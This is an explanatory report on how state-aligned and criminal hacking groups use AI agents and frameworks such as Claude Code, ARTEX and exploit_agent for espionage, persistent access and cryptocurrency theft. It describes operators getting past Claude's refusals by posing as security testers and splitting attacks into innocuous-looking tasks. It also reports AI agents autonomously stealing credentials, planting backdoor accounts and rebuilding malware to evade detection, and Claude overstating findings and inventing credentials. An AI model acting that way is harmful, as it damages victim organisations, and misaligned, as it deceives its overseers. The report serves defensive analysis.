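# How state-aligned hackers use AI-driven intrusion tools for sanctions evasion, intelligence collection and persistent access

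## The groups, the tools and the three purposes

State-aligned hackers break into computer networks to serve a government's interests. Some are government officers, some are contractors, and some are criminals the government chooses to leave alone. Western governments and security firms most often report on groups that work for, or at least in the interest of, China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. Since 2025, some of these groups have begun to hand parts of the work to AI agents, which are language models that use tools and can take many steps toward a goal by themselves.

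Tulsi Gabbard (2026), the US Director of National Intelligence, told the House intelligence committee in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* that these four states and ransomware gangs carry out break-ins to collect intelligence, create options for future disruption, and make money.

### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer system or network, and the word covers everything from the first look at the target to the removal of data. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a white paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), divides an attack into four stages: survey, delivery, breach and affect. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of hacking methods, divides the same process into fourteen goals. Most of the activity is reconnaissance, entry, spreading, theft or keeping access.

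During reconnaissance, the intruder studies the target from outside, learning who works there, what they post on LinkedIn, and which equipment and software can be reached from the internet. This can take months when the intruder is after a specific victim. During entry, the intruder gains a first foothold, typically through a stolen or guessed password, an email with a malicious link or attachment, or a software flaw that the owner has not fixed. Skilled groups can find flaws that nobody else knows of, but the NCSC observed that attackers of every skill level tend to try openly available tools first.

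The first machine seldom holds what the intruder came for, so they spread to others. They use the stolen account's legitimate rights to reach other systems and look for an administrator's account, which opens most of the rest. Theft means copying data and moving it out, and staying means setting up a way back in that still works after a restart, a password change or a partial clean-up.

The order is not fixed. An intruder may set up a way back in within minutes of entry, long before finding anything to steal, and may have to start reconnaissance again once inside. According to the NCSC, capable attackers finish by either wiping their traces and leaving or keeping a route open to use again or sell.

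### Language models, agents and frameworks

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text, including computer code, in answer to requests. It does not act on a network by itself, so a hacker who uses only a language model has to read its answers and type in the commands. A China-based group that Google labels UNC795 worked in roughly this way, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Its members used Google's Gemini model several days a week to fix code and do research, and Gemini did not comply when they tried to build things that broke Google's rules.

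An AI agent can act on its own output. The software around the model lets it run a program, feeds back the result, and lets it choose the next step, until it reaches the goal or a limit stops it. Trend Micro's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) describes an intrusion at an organisation in Thailand that used such an agent. (An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a capable group that stays with its targets.) Trend Micro could not identify the attackers but thinks they may be the China-aligned group Earth Lamia. They used Claude Code, a commercial coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, and got it to cooperate by presenting the break-in as a legitimate security test. The agent then carried out the spreading stage without a human directing each step. It scanned the internal network, tried several known flaws, collected passwords and tried passwords against other accounts.

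An agent framework is software that splits a large goal into tasks, assigns them to agents and records the results. Several frameworks are free to download because security firms use them for penetration testing, in which a client pays a tester to break in and report the weaknesses. These include PentAGI and ARTEX. ARTEX appeared in July 2026, and attackers have since used it in real intrusions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) warns that such frameworks give anyone much of the tooling that the company had documented in November 2025 in a campaign by a suspected state-sponsored group. In the newer operations, humans still set the targets and reviewed the results.

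Autonomy and uplift help in judging how much these groups' use of AI matters. Autonomy is the share of an operation's steps and decisions that the AI takes without a human. Uplift is how much more a group achieves with AI than it would without it, and Anthropic looks for it in speed, scale and depth. An operation can be high in one and low in the other. A chatbot that drafts a perfect letter in Japanese for an operator who doesn't speak the language has almost no autonomy, yet the letter may determine whether the group gets in. An agent that explores a network for a day and finds nothing is highly autonomous but provides very little uplift.

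### Who counts as state-aligned

Governments have used outsiders for this work from the start. Maurer's 2018 book on such proxies, *Cyber Mercenaries*, describes a 1986 case in which German hackers searched thousands of American computer files and sold what they took to the KGB.

States control the hackers who work for them to varying degrees. Control is tightest over serving officers, such as the five members of China's People's Liberation Army whom the United States indicted in 2014. Next are contractors under what Maurer calls delegation, in which the state hands over a task and keeps effective control. In orchestration, the state gives money or logistical help to people who share its ideology, and controls them more loosely. The loosest relationship is what Maurer calls "sanctioning" (unrelated to economic sanctions), in which a state makes hacking from its territory possible by ignoring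 it.

*States and Their Proxies in Cyber Operations* (Weber, 2018), a review of Maurer's book, doubts that delegation and orchestration can be separated so clearly. American contractors, Maurer's example of a businesslike arrangement, need citizenship and a security clearance for this work, and those requirements presume some shared allegiance. *Beyond Attribution* (Healey, 2012) had earlier proposed a spectrum of state responsibility, ranging from governments that ignore attacks to those that encourage, support or conduct them. Healey reasoned that policymakers can often act once they know which nation to blame, even when nobody can identify the individual attacker.

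"State-aligned" covers this whole scale, but not everyone who hacks from a given country. In its list of tracked groups, Microsoft gives Cinnamon Tempest a Chinese origin but classes it as financially motivated, separately from the groups it ties to the Chinese state.

### What the four states want

According to Maurer, China moved from tolerating hackers under Jiang Zemin to backing them under Hu Jintao and delegating to them under Xi Jinping. Microsoft lists one private contractor, i-Soon, separately as Houndstooth Typhoon. ODNI (2026), the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, calls China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks. China wants secrets and lasting access to US infrastructure that would help it in a war.

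Weber describes the boundary between Russia's criminal underground and the experts of the FSB, the domestic security service, as fluid. The state tolerates criminals as long as they target victims abroad. ODNI rates Russia as a threat for both attacks and foreign intelligence. In the first half of 2026, Trend Micro saw Russia's hackers concentrate on government, defence and wartime aid in Ukraine and among its partners.

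North Korea's first aim is money. Trend Micro suspects that separate cells use the same malware and that each has to fund itself, which would explain why analysts find the groups so hard to tell apart. ODNI puts the proceeds of cryptocurrency heists and other financial crime at at least $1 billion a year, and Gabbard said that the heists alone probably brought in $2 billion in 2025. Both connect the money to the regime's weapons programmes. It is less clear how much North Korea also spies. Trend Micro calls espionage an opportunistic by-product, whereas ODNI counts it among the main aims, as a way to fill gaps in weapons programmes, and Google has found one North Korean group, UNC2970, consistently targeting defence companies. Trend Micro's description probably fits the money-making cells better than North Korea's hacking as a whole.

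Iran is Maurer's main example of orchestration. Since 2012, it has coordinated and paid students who used to hack independently. It uses hacking both to spy and to cause damage. Trend Micro reports that Iran-aligned hackers tampered with fuel-tank gauges at US sites. On 11 March 2026, during the war with the United States and Israel, a group with links to Iran claimed to have erased 200,000 systems at an American medical technology company.

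### How the groups get their names

No central authority names hacking groups. Each company labels the activity it can see, so one group may have half a dozen names. Microsoft (2023) switched to weather-themed names, in which the second word gives the country and the first distinguishes groups within it. Microsoft also uses Tempest as the second word for crime and Flood for influence operations. A cluster that its analysts cannot yet place is called Storm plus a four-digit number until they have high confidence about who is behind the activity. The older APT numbers come from the security firm Mandiant, now part of Google, which uses UNC for clusters it has not yet categorised. CrowdStrike, another security firm, names groups after animals.

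| State | Microsoft family | One group in it | Other names for that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Typhoon | Violet Typhoon | APT31, Judgment Panda |
| Russia | Blizzard | Midnight Blizzard | APT29, Cozy Bear |
| North Korea | Sleet | Sapphire Sleet | BlueNoroff, Stardust Chollima |
| Iran | Sandstorm | Mint Sandstorm | APT35, Charming Kitten |

The matches are rough. CrowdStrike's Labyrinth Chollima, for instance, corresponds to four Sleet groups in Microsoft's list. Microsoft and CrowdStrike have since mapped their names onto each other, but Microsoft said it was not trying to create a single naming standard.

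Anthropic assigns GTG (Generative Threat Group) numbers to actors it has caught misusing AI, whoever they work for, so a number alone does not imply a link to a state. Anthropic's attribution of GTG-20006 is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard. GTG-50014 covers suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment to keep it private.

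### Resources, information, position

Sanctions evasion means obtaining money, goods or technology that sanctions are supposed to keep from a state. Intelligence collection means learning what others plan, own or can do. Persistent access is a foothold in a network that the group keeps for later use and that survives attempts to remove it. Analysts call this pre-positioning when the group plans to use the foothold to disrupt a system in a future crisis.

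Stolen technology can serve sanctions evasion or intelligence collection. A state might use a stolen design file to build a part it cannot buy, or an analyst might use the same file to work out how far an enemy's drone can fly.

Most intrusions also involve staying in a network, so it is easy to overstate how often persistent access is the purpose. IBM's *MITRE ATT&CK framework* explains persistence as keeping access through shutdowns and reconfigurations, which a thief also needs. Persistent access becomes a purpose when it outlasts the theft or when no theft takes place. For example, Microsoft has described the Chinese group Flax Typhoon getting into Taiwanese organisations and then taking no further action.

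Sabotage uses up the access an attacker has gained. The erasure that the Iran-linked group claimed would be sabotage, and any quiet access before it may have been pre-positioning. Influence operations try to shift an audience's perceptions or decisions by manipulation. A stolen mailbox can supply material for one, but the theft itself is still collection. Ordinary crime can look identical to sanctions evasion to the victim, and the difference is who benefits. Microsoft therefore defines nation-state actors by whom they act for, whether they spy, steal or retaliate.

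### One break-in, three purposes

The way hackers break in reveals little about their purpose, as an invented case shows. A firm in central Europe makes flight controllers for drones, some of which end up in Ukraine. An engineer at the firm opens a job description from a recruiter and loses control of a work account. An AI agent then takes over the intrusion. By morning it has mapped the network, collected more passwords and found the design archive, the sales director's mailbox, the payment system and the server that sends software updates to customers' drones.

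If the firm's investigators catch the intrusion at this point, they can work out how the intruder got in but can hardly tell why, because groups from any of the four states, or a criminal gang, could have left these traces. If the intruder then spends a week redirecting two large payments and copying the production files for a controller that its sponsor cannot legally import, the purpose would be sanctions evasion. If it leaves the payments alone and takes the mailbox, the delivery dates and the names of the Ukrainian buyers, the purpose would be intelligence collection. It might instead copy almost nothing, create a second administrator account and return once a month to check that the account still works, which would be persistent access. If that account reaches the update server, pre-positioning becomes the obvious suspicion, because somebody may want those drones to fail on a particular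 day.

GTG-20006 exported whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. It also stole the development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart, identifying the parts, the suppliers and a product that the maker had not announced. In the same campaign, it used AI to register its own devices with victims' cloud accounts to keep its access. Anthropic treats the case as espionage, which fits the other targets, including Ukrainian government bodies and embassies. But a list of parts and suppliers would also be useful to a country that sanctions have cut off from such components. An AI company would find it hard to see from its own servers whether any Russian drone maker received the list.

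## How much of an intrusion the tools carry out

An AI company can usually tell more about how an intruder worked than about why. Its servers keep the intruder's requests, and their pace and content often show whether a person typed them or a program sent them. Analysts use these records to estimate how autonomous an operation was. A single percentage can leave out a lot, so a fuller assessment also covers who chooses the target, who chooses the next step, who executes it and who reviews the result.

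### Four levels of autonomy

At the lowest level, the model gives advice and a person does all four things. Members of UNC795 worked this way when they asked Gemini for help with code and decided for themselves what to do with the answers.

An AI tool can run the commands itself while a person decides where it goes next. GTG-20006, the Russian group that stole the drone files, used Claude this way. Anthropic saw the model run commands on victims' machines, collect passwords and move between systems under an operator's direction.

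An orchestrator gets a target and a goal from a person and works out the steps. It may split the job among other agents and read their results before choosing what to do next. The person steps in at certain points to approve an action or review results. Claude Code acted as the orchestrator for one stage of the intrusion in Thailand, and for nearly all of an operation by the group Anthropic calls GTG-1002.

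A scheduled operation starts without anyone at the keyboard, either at a set time or after an outside event, such as a software maker releasing a fix. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking espionage group that Anthropic caught in 2026, ran thirteen agents on a schedule to visit chosen websites and download what they found. Another program then scored the material and summarised it in the style of an intelligence report. People still made the important choices, but in advance, when they wrote the instructions.

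| Level | Who chooses the target | Who chooses the next step | Who executes it | Who reviews the result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Human | Human | Human | Human | UNC795 with Gemini |
| Executor under direction | Human | Human | AI | Human | GTG-20006 inside victims' networks |
| Orchestrator | Human | AI | AI | Human, at checkpoints | GTG-1002 |
| Scheduled operation | Human, in advance | AI | AI | Human, later, if at all | GTG-10007's collection agents |

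One group can work at several levels of autonomy at once, so it makes more sense to judge autonomy by task than for a whole group. While GTG-10007's collection agents ran on a timetable, other agents searched security products and network equipment for unknown flaws around the clock and tested their attacks on copies in the group's own lab. Members were more involved in actual break-ins, and they concentrated that hands-on work on victims inside China. GTG-20006 also mixed levels. Its agents rebuilt the group's malware whenever a security product recognised it, and people mainly stepped in to adjust the instructions.

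Attack software ran unattended long before language models existed. The Morris worm spread across the early internet in 1988 with nobody steering it. But a worm repeats the few techniques its author wrote into it. A language model can choose its next step based on what it has just found, even on systems its operator has never heard of, which used to require a skilled person.

### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation that used its coding agent. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.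 Over ten days, Anthropic investigated the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations.

The group had built its own agent framework around Claude Code. It tracked each target, the phase of the attack and the results so far, and it handed small jobs to many instances of Claude. Other parts of the framework connected Claude to security tools that anyone can download, such as network scanners and password crackers. The operation relied on these tools far more than on custom malware, and the group put its engineering effort into making the pieces work together.

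Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work. The operators got around the training by posing as employees of legitimate security firms running defensive tests. They also split the attack into tasks that looked like routine technical work, so an instance of Claude checking a password or scanning a server was never given the task's real purpose. This worked long enough for them to launch the campaign, but their sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection.

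An attack began when a person entered a target. Claude then mapped the target's systems, often working on several organisations at once, looked for a weakness, and wrote and tested code to exploit it. It reported its findings to a person, who decided whether to go ahead. Once inside, Claude collected passwords and certificates. A person reviewed them and authorised their use, and Claude worked out which systems each one opened. At the end, a person decided what data to take and keep.

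Claude took notes throughout, so operators could pause and resume a campaign or hand it to another operator. Anthropic found signs that the group passed its persistent access to other teams after collecting what it wanted.

In one worked example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours in a victim's database, and the human spent five to twenty minutes. The human's control in the database example seems weaker than the word "approval" suggests. Claude logged in with stolen credentials, copied account details, created a new account as a way back in, downloaded the results and sorted them by intelligence value before a person reviewed the findings and approved what the group would finally extract.

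Claude also made mistakes that slowed the group down. It frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made things up. For example, it reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check every result, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### What the 80 to 90% counts

Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work independently and that humans contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. It based the estimate on the operation's tempo, request volume and activity patterns. At its peak the operation made thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than any person could type. This is good evidence that a program was running the attack but weaker evidence for any particular percentage, and Anthropic did not publish a formula.

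"Tactical" covers tasks like scanning, testing weaknesses, trying passwords and sorting stolen data. There are so many of these tasks that, on any count by volume, an agent that checks hundreds of services counts for more than a person who decides to attack a government agency. In the two worked examples, the human share of the time is between about 1% and 14%, depending on which ends of the time ranges one pairs. The human share is much larger if one counts only the decisions that could have stopped the operation, because choosing the target, launching the exploit and using stolen passwords on sensitive systems all required a person's decision.

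The figure also leaves out work that never passed through Claude. People had to build the framework, choose 30 organisations to target and, presumably, read what came back. Anthropic cannot see that work, or what the other teams did with the access they took over. People may also have checked some of Claude's false results out of Anthropic's sight, in which case the human share of the work was larger than it appeared. The figure measures work rather than success, since the AI also did most of the labour on the about 25 targets where Anthropic confirmed no intrusion.

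When Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 came out, several security researchers complained that it gave them nothing to check. Such reports usually include indicators of compromise, traces such as network addresses, domain names and file fingerprints that other companies can search for in their own records. This one contains none and names no victim, so outsiders could not confirm the intrusions or test the percentage.

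The complaint is fair, but Anthropic did share information with affected organisations, the authorities and industry partners, who could act on it. A group that mostly uses common, freely available tools also leaves fewer distinctive traces than one that writes its own malware. Even so, GTG-1002 must have connected from some network addresses, which Anthropic could have published. The company's September 2026 report does list indicators for several groups, including GTG-20006, which answers the complaint for the later cases but not for GTG-1002.

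Other companies have since found similar operations and collected their own evidence, which makes the general picture easier to believe. In October 2026 CrowdStrike recovered the working transcripts of AI agents from a server that a Chinese group using ARTEX had left partly exposed. The 80 to 90% figure is still one company's estimate of what happened on its own service.

### ARTEX

GTG-1002 had to build its agent framework, but from the summer of 2026 hackers could download one called ARTEX. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) dates its release to 26 July, when a developer with the username Autumn-27 published it on the code-sharing site GitHub under an open-source licence. The *Wall Street Journal* has identified the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese engineer. In September ARTEX won a contest for AI hacking tools that the Chinese technology company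 Baidu ran, according to IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026), which reports research by the cloud security firm Wiz.

The operator gives ARTEX a target and an objective in ordinary language. A planner agent picks the next step, and worker agents carry it out with standard testing tools. Every result goes into a shared map of the systems and weaknesses found so far, which the planner uses to pick the following step. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), the framework needs very little human input once the objective is set. That makes it an orchestrator in the sense above.

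ARTEX has no language model of its own, so the operator connects an external one. It works with Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, and with Chinese models such as DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. The FBI found that Chinese models were the most common on attacker-controlled installations, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. These models are capable and fairly cheap, and they show no reluctance when the operator describes the job as a penetration test.

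This choice of model also affects who can catch the attackers. Anthropic discovered GTG-1002 because the group used Claude. When a group runs an openly available model on its own machines, no provider can notice the activity or close the account, so defenders depend on what they can see in victims' networks, or on mistakes like the exposed server that CrowdStrike found.

#### The withdrawal and the copies

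Attackers were using ARTEX by August. The early attacks that drew public attention were on South Korean financial institutions and exposed personal information on about 67,000 people. Attacks on Japanese companies followed in October. On 8 October the developer announced that they would stop updating the project and make it closed source. They denied any connection with the attacks and described ARTEX as a tool for learning, research and authorised testing. The public code disappeared from GitHub around the same time.

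By then it was too late to recall ARTEX. Wiz counted more than 12,000 forks, which are full copies that GitHub users can make with one click. That number is odd because popular projects normally have more stars, GitHub's version of bookmarks, than forks, and Censys, a company that scans the internet, estimated that ARTEX had only 1,500 to 2,000 stars after its first ten weeks. But even if there were only as many forks as stars, there would be far more copies than anybody could track down. ReversingLabs, a software security company, examined 184 samples and sorted them into 11 families that share the same core, some of them under new names. ARTEX also has an English translation and a commercial edition, ARTEX PRO.

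A ready-made ARTEX package on the software registry Docker Hub contained a backdoor that let outsiders control the computer running it. Users downloaded the package about 9,000 times, and 62 installations visible from the internet were running it between 2 and 4 November. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found no public report that anyone had used the backdoor.

Estimates of how many people run ARTEX vary with the method. The FBI cited researchers who had found over 1,600 control panels open to the internet in early November. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a news summary, gives a count of 8,427 panels from June to 24 November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the developer withdrew the code. It adds that some of the panels belong to researchers and professional testers. Neither count includes installations behind a firewall, where a careful attacker would keep theirs.

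#### The FBI alert of 13 November

The FBI issued its alert about ARTEX on 13 November, listing targets in government, finance, defence, energy, healthcare and several other sectors. It warned that the framework lets people with little technical skill run complex attacks on many organisations at once. In some intrusions, the attackers gained privileged access, meaning an administrator's level of control, less than three hours after first targeting the victim. ARTEX makes a lot of noise on a network, but at that speed defenders may have little time to react.

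The government alert is mostly not independent confirmation, because most of its case detail came from companies, as YAC News points out. Microsoft supplied the three-hour figure, and CrowdStrike, the security firm Zscaler and the European Union's cyber response team supplied the South Korean cases.

Versions of the alert also differ on at least one important detail, which concerns ConnectWise, a maker of software that IT firms use to manage their customers' systems. In one version of the FBI's text, the compromise of ConnectWise's cloud backup service "enabled access to" more than 2,250 customer environments. In the text that JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprinted on 19 November, the compromise led to attempted sign-ins at those customers. YAC News, crediting Microsoft, also describes attempts. The weaker wording is safer to rely on, and the difference is large because the attempts may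 all have failed.

The FBI widened its warning on 5 December with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), which treats ARTEX as one example of a shift towards largely automated attacks. ("Super intelligence" is the current US administration's official term for AI.) The notice describes campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure, including government and law enforcement. The FBI did not identify who was responsible, as Skinner (2026) noted in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. Earlier that week, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Neither statement helps to separate state-aligned groups from criminals.

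#### Six groups on Microsoft's list

Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026), published on 25 November, lists six groups that have abused the framework: the Chinese groups Crystal Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, the North Korean groups Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet, and two clusters without a permanent name, Storm-0940 and Storm-3358. IntelFusions describes Storm-0940 as aligned with the Chinese state.

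Microsoft also tied Storm-0940 to the ConnectWise compromise. Wiz saw overlapping activity in October, when an attacker using ARTEX repeatedly probed the login systems of several IT and software companies. A software supplier is a good target for such a tool because one successful break-in can open a route to every customer.

Salt Typhoon was notorious before ARTEX existed. US agencies believe that it broke into at least nine telecommunications companies in 2024. Its use of ARTEX, a free tool, suggests that ARTEX saves effort even for people who could manage without it. According to Microsoft, the six groups use ARTEX to speed up what they already did, such as scouting networks, attacking passwords and exploiting web applications. Greig's *Microsoft* (2026), a news story about the findings, quotes the company as saying that ARTEX introduces no new attack techniques.

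The same story includes Microsoft's statement that ARTEX can go from reconnaissance to lasting, privileged access "in a matter of minutes". Microsoft is describing what the tool can do, whereas the FBI's "under three hours" describes some real intrusions. Both times depend heavily on the victim. A human attacker might also need only minutes to compromise an organisation that had left an administrator's password unprotected online.

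CrowdStrike's case makes it easier to judge how often ARTEX fails. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a Chinese group that combined ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. The Hacker News's *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that the group targeted over 200 organisations and that CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside the networks of nine. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike* (2026), a summary of the findings, attacks on organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days came from a single ARTEX controller.

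Nine out of 200 is a success rate of less than 5%, though the true rate may be higher because CrowdStrike cannot see into every network. A low rate would matter less to this group than to a team of human hackers, who might need weeks for each target and would have to choose carefully. A failed attempt with these tools uses only some computing time. Vapor Panda's successes included foreign ministries, so even a few were useful.

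### Other public frameworks

ARTEX is the best-known of several frameworks. Its design drew on CAIRN, another Chinese-developed tool. Google has seen CAIRN used against an American aerospace organisation, and a tool derived from PentAGI used to scan organisations across Asia. Google also found a group with links to China building its own framework, probably for espionage.

Criminals use these frameworks in much the same way. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking group that Anthropic considers financially motivated, pointed an open-source testing platform at its targets' web applications. Worker agents attacked live systems without supervision and put any credentials they found in the operator's workspace. In a case that Google described in September 2026, a financially motivated attacker took less than six hours to plan, build and run a mass theft of credentials. The attacker used an AI coding chatbot,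 a simple prompt and a set of prepared instructions, ITPro reported, and evidently did not need a named framework.

Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) attributes the recent highly automated intrusions to attackers who have repurposed such frameworks for attacks. Since the frameworks are public, finding one in a victim's network gives almost no indication of whether a government was involved.

### exploit_agent

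On 16 November 2026, Google reported an attack that went further than ARTEX. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, wrote that Google's analysts believed it was the first attack that AI ran from beginning to end without human involvement. They named the system behind it exploit_agent and found it on a server that its owner had left exposed.

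exploit_agent takes advantage of the way software makers repair their products. A fix changes the code, and anybody who compares the code before and after can often work out what was wrong with it. Organisations that have not installed the fix yet are still vulnerable. Skilled attackers have long exploited this gap, but the comparison takes expertise and time. exploit_agent links several AI agents that watch widely used software continuously. When a fix appears, they infer the flaw, draft an exploit and launch it. The same server held stolen data, together with scripts for exploring networks, guessing passwords and installing backdoors on websites. One of the scripts deleted the backdoors of rival hackers.

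In terms of the four questions, exploit_agent is a scheduled operation triggered by the release of a fix. The AI chose the steps and carried them out, but it is less clear that it chose the victims. The stolen data pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education, which looks like a preference that a person built in. People also wrote the system, connected it to the language models and presumably meant to use what it stole. "Fully automated" therefore reasonably describes the intrusions but not the whole operation.

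It may not have been the first, since two months earlier Anthropic had described GTG-50020's agents attacking live systems without supervision, although an operator had chosen the targets. Google makes a stronger point about what it calls the full automation of both finding and exploiting flaws.

There is also no public measure of how well exploit_agent works. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) noted that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. Automated exploit-writing still produces many exploits that fail. After the makers of PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most of them did not work, and Google thinks that AI probably wrote them. Claude's invented credentials in the GTG-1002 operation were an earlier form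 of the same problem. An unattended system can cope with it by testing each exploit on real targets and discarding those that fail, but this produces many failed attacks that defenders can see.

#### Who ran it

Google did not name a group or a state. It inferred that the operators speak Russian from comments in the code and from a configuration file with instructions for the user. Criminals in many countries use Russian as a working language, and comments are easy to fake. Even if the operators live in Russia, they could be working for the state, working with its tolerance or unconnected to it.

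In its public account, as Otto relays it, Google gives no motive. Matthews calls the operators of such systems "criminals", though that may just be a convenient word for people who break into computers. The script that removed rivals' backdoors fits a criminal who wants sole use of a hacked website, and entertainment sites are an unlikely priority for an intelligence service. But a Russian service might well be interested in French media. The evidence leans towards crime, but not strongly enough to classify the operators. The case also doesn't show that any state-aligned group has run intrusions from start to finish without people.

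### Whether more autonomy means more danger

In the documented cases, the most autonomous operations were not the most harmful. GTG-10007's thirteen collection agents worked with nobody present, and much of what they gathered was material that anyone can read online, such as contract notices on US military websites. GTG-20006 had an operator directing the AI inside victims' networks, and it took more than 300,000 national identity records, along with registry data on over half a million companies, from one government technology authority in North Africa.

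Human involvement can also make an operation more effective. GTG-1002's operators caught false results before anybody acted on them and decided which organisations were worth the risk of discovery. exploit_agent had no such human review during an attack. The choice of target is especially important to a state-aligned group, because an intelligence service gains more from breaching one foreign ministry than a hundred online shops.

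Autonomy can still be harmful. In a criminal case from Anthropic's September 2026 report, a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The intruder then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work. A person had to want that data, but few people could have gone through so many organisations' systems in a day and a half, and that speed left the victims little time to shut the intruder out.

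Autonomy seems to matter most when an attacker has a valuable foothold or a long list of targets, because it removes the need for a skilled person at each one. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, similarly said that most attackers still go after known flaws that nobody has fixed, but much faster and on a larger scale. An organisation that installs fixes within hours would be a hard target for nearly every system described here, whether a person or an AI was choosing the next step.

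## Sanctions evasion by stealing cryptocurrency

If AI makes intrusions faster and cheaper, the effect should be easiest to see where a state hacks for money, because stolen money can be counted. The main case is North Korea, whose hackers have stolen billions of dollars in cryptocurrency and now use AI in much of their work. It is much harder to establish that they stole more because of AI.

### Two meanings of sanctions evasion

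Sanctions are legal prohibitions by a government or the UN Security Council on certain dealings with a state, company or person, such as buying its coal or holding its money. In law, sanctions evasion means doing what is prohibited or hiding it. A trader who ships North Korean coal under papers that name another country evades sanctions, and so does a bank that knowingly moves the payment. US sanctions orders typically forbid any transaction that "evades or avoids" their other prohibitions, and EU rules ban knowingly taking part in schemes to get around them.

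Stealing from a cryptocurrency exchange is a crime with or without sanctions. But when a sanctioned state's hackers do it, the state gets money that the sanctions were meant to keep from it, which weakens their effect. Threat reports and news stories generally use "sanctions evasion" in a wider sense that includes such theft. In *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, for instance, Radcliffe wrote of North Korea's reliance on digital theft "to evade international sanctions".

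The theft leads to sanctions evasion in the strict sense when the thieves need help spending the money. Since 2016 the UN has required all countries to freeze the assets of the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the military intelligence agency that runs many of North Korea's hacking groups. An exchange or money changer that knowingly handles the proceeds for the bureau is dealing with a sanctioned party, even if it had no part in the break-in.

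### Why North Korea needs foreign currency

Foreign sellers don't accept the North Korean won, so the government needs dollars, euros or Chinese yuan to buy oil, machine parts and other goods abroad. The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions in 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test, and in 2017 it closed off most of the country's legal ways to earn foreign currency. That year's resolutions ban other countries from buying North Korean coal, iron ore, seafood and textiles. They also ordered governments to send North Korean workers home by December 2019, and they limit refined oil imports to 500,000 barrels a year. Older resolutions ban the country's arms trade and restrict its banks' business abroad.

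Until 2024 the main official source on how North Korea got around these rules was the UN Panel of Experts, a team of investigators that the Security Council set up in 2009. In March 2024 the Panel reported that it was investigating 58 suspected North Korean attacks on cryptocurrency companies, worth about $3 billion in total, between 2017 and 2023. It also cited one government's estimate that hacking produced about half of the country's foreign currency, and another government's estimate that hacking paid for 40% of its weapons of mass destruction programmes.

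Russia vetoed the renewal of the Panel's mandate that same month, and the Panel stopped work at the end of April. In October 2024 eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to continue the monitoring. It has no UN mandate, and neither Russia nor China takes part. In an October 2025 report on hacking and remote workers, the MSMT estimated that cryptocurrency theft had supplied about a third of North Korea's foreign currency in 2024.

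"Half" and "a third" are both estimates about a country that publishes no accounts, so the gap between them doesn't necessarily mean that theft became less important. The link to weapons is also hard to establish, because no official body has publicly traced particular stolen coins to a particular missile, and stolen money spent on fuel frees other money for warheads. Still, the North Korean government spends heavily on weapons, and any large addition to its foreign currency probably helps it do so.

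North Korea has also earned $22 billion since 2022 by supporting Russia's war in Ukraine, according to an estimate cited in *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (Lee, 2026). Adam Farrar of Bloomberg Economics told Lee that the stolen money, together with closer ties to Moscow and Beijing, gives Kim Jong Un less reason to compromise on nuclear weapons. The thefts may therefore now serve more to help North Korea refuse a nuclear deal than to keep the state solvent.

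### How a theft works, and where AI comes in

Cryptocurrency is recorded on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain. Each address on the ledger has a secret key, and whoever controls the key can send the address's funds anywhere. No bank can reverse the payment. Exchanges, where customers buy and sell coins, keep much of their customers' money in a few wallets. (A "wallet" can mean an address or the software that manages its key.) An exchange can therefore lose a large sum in one fraudulent transfer.

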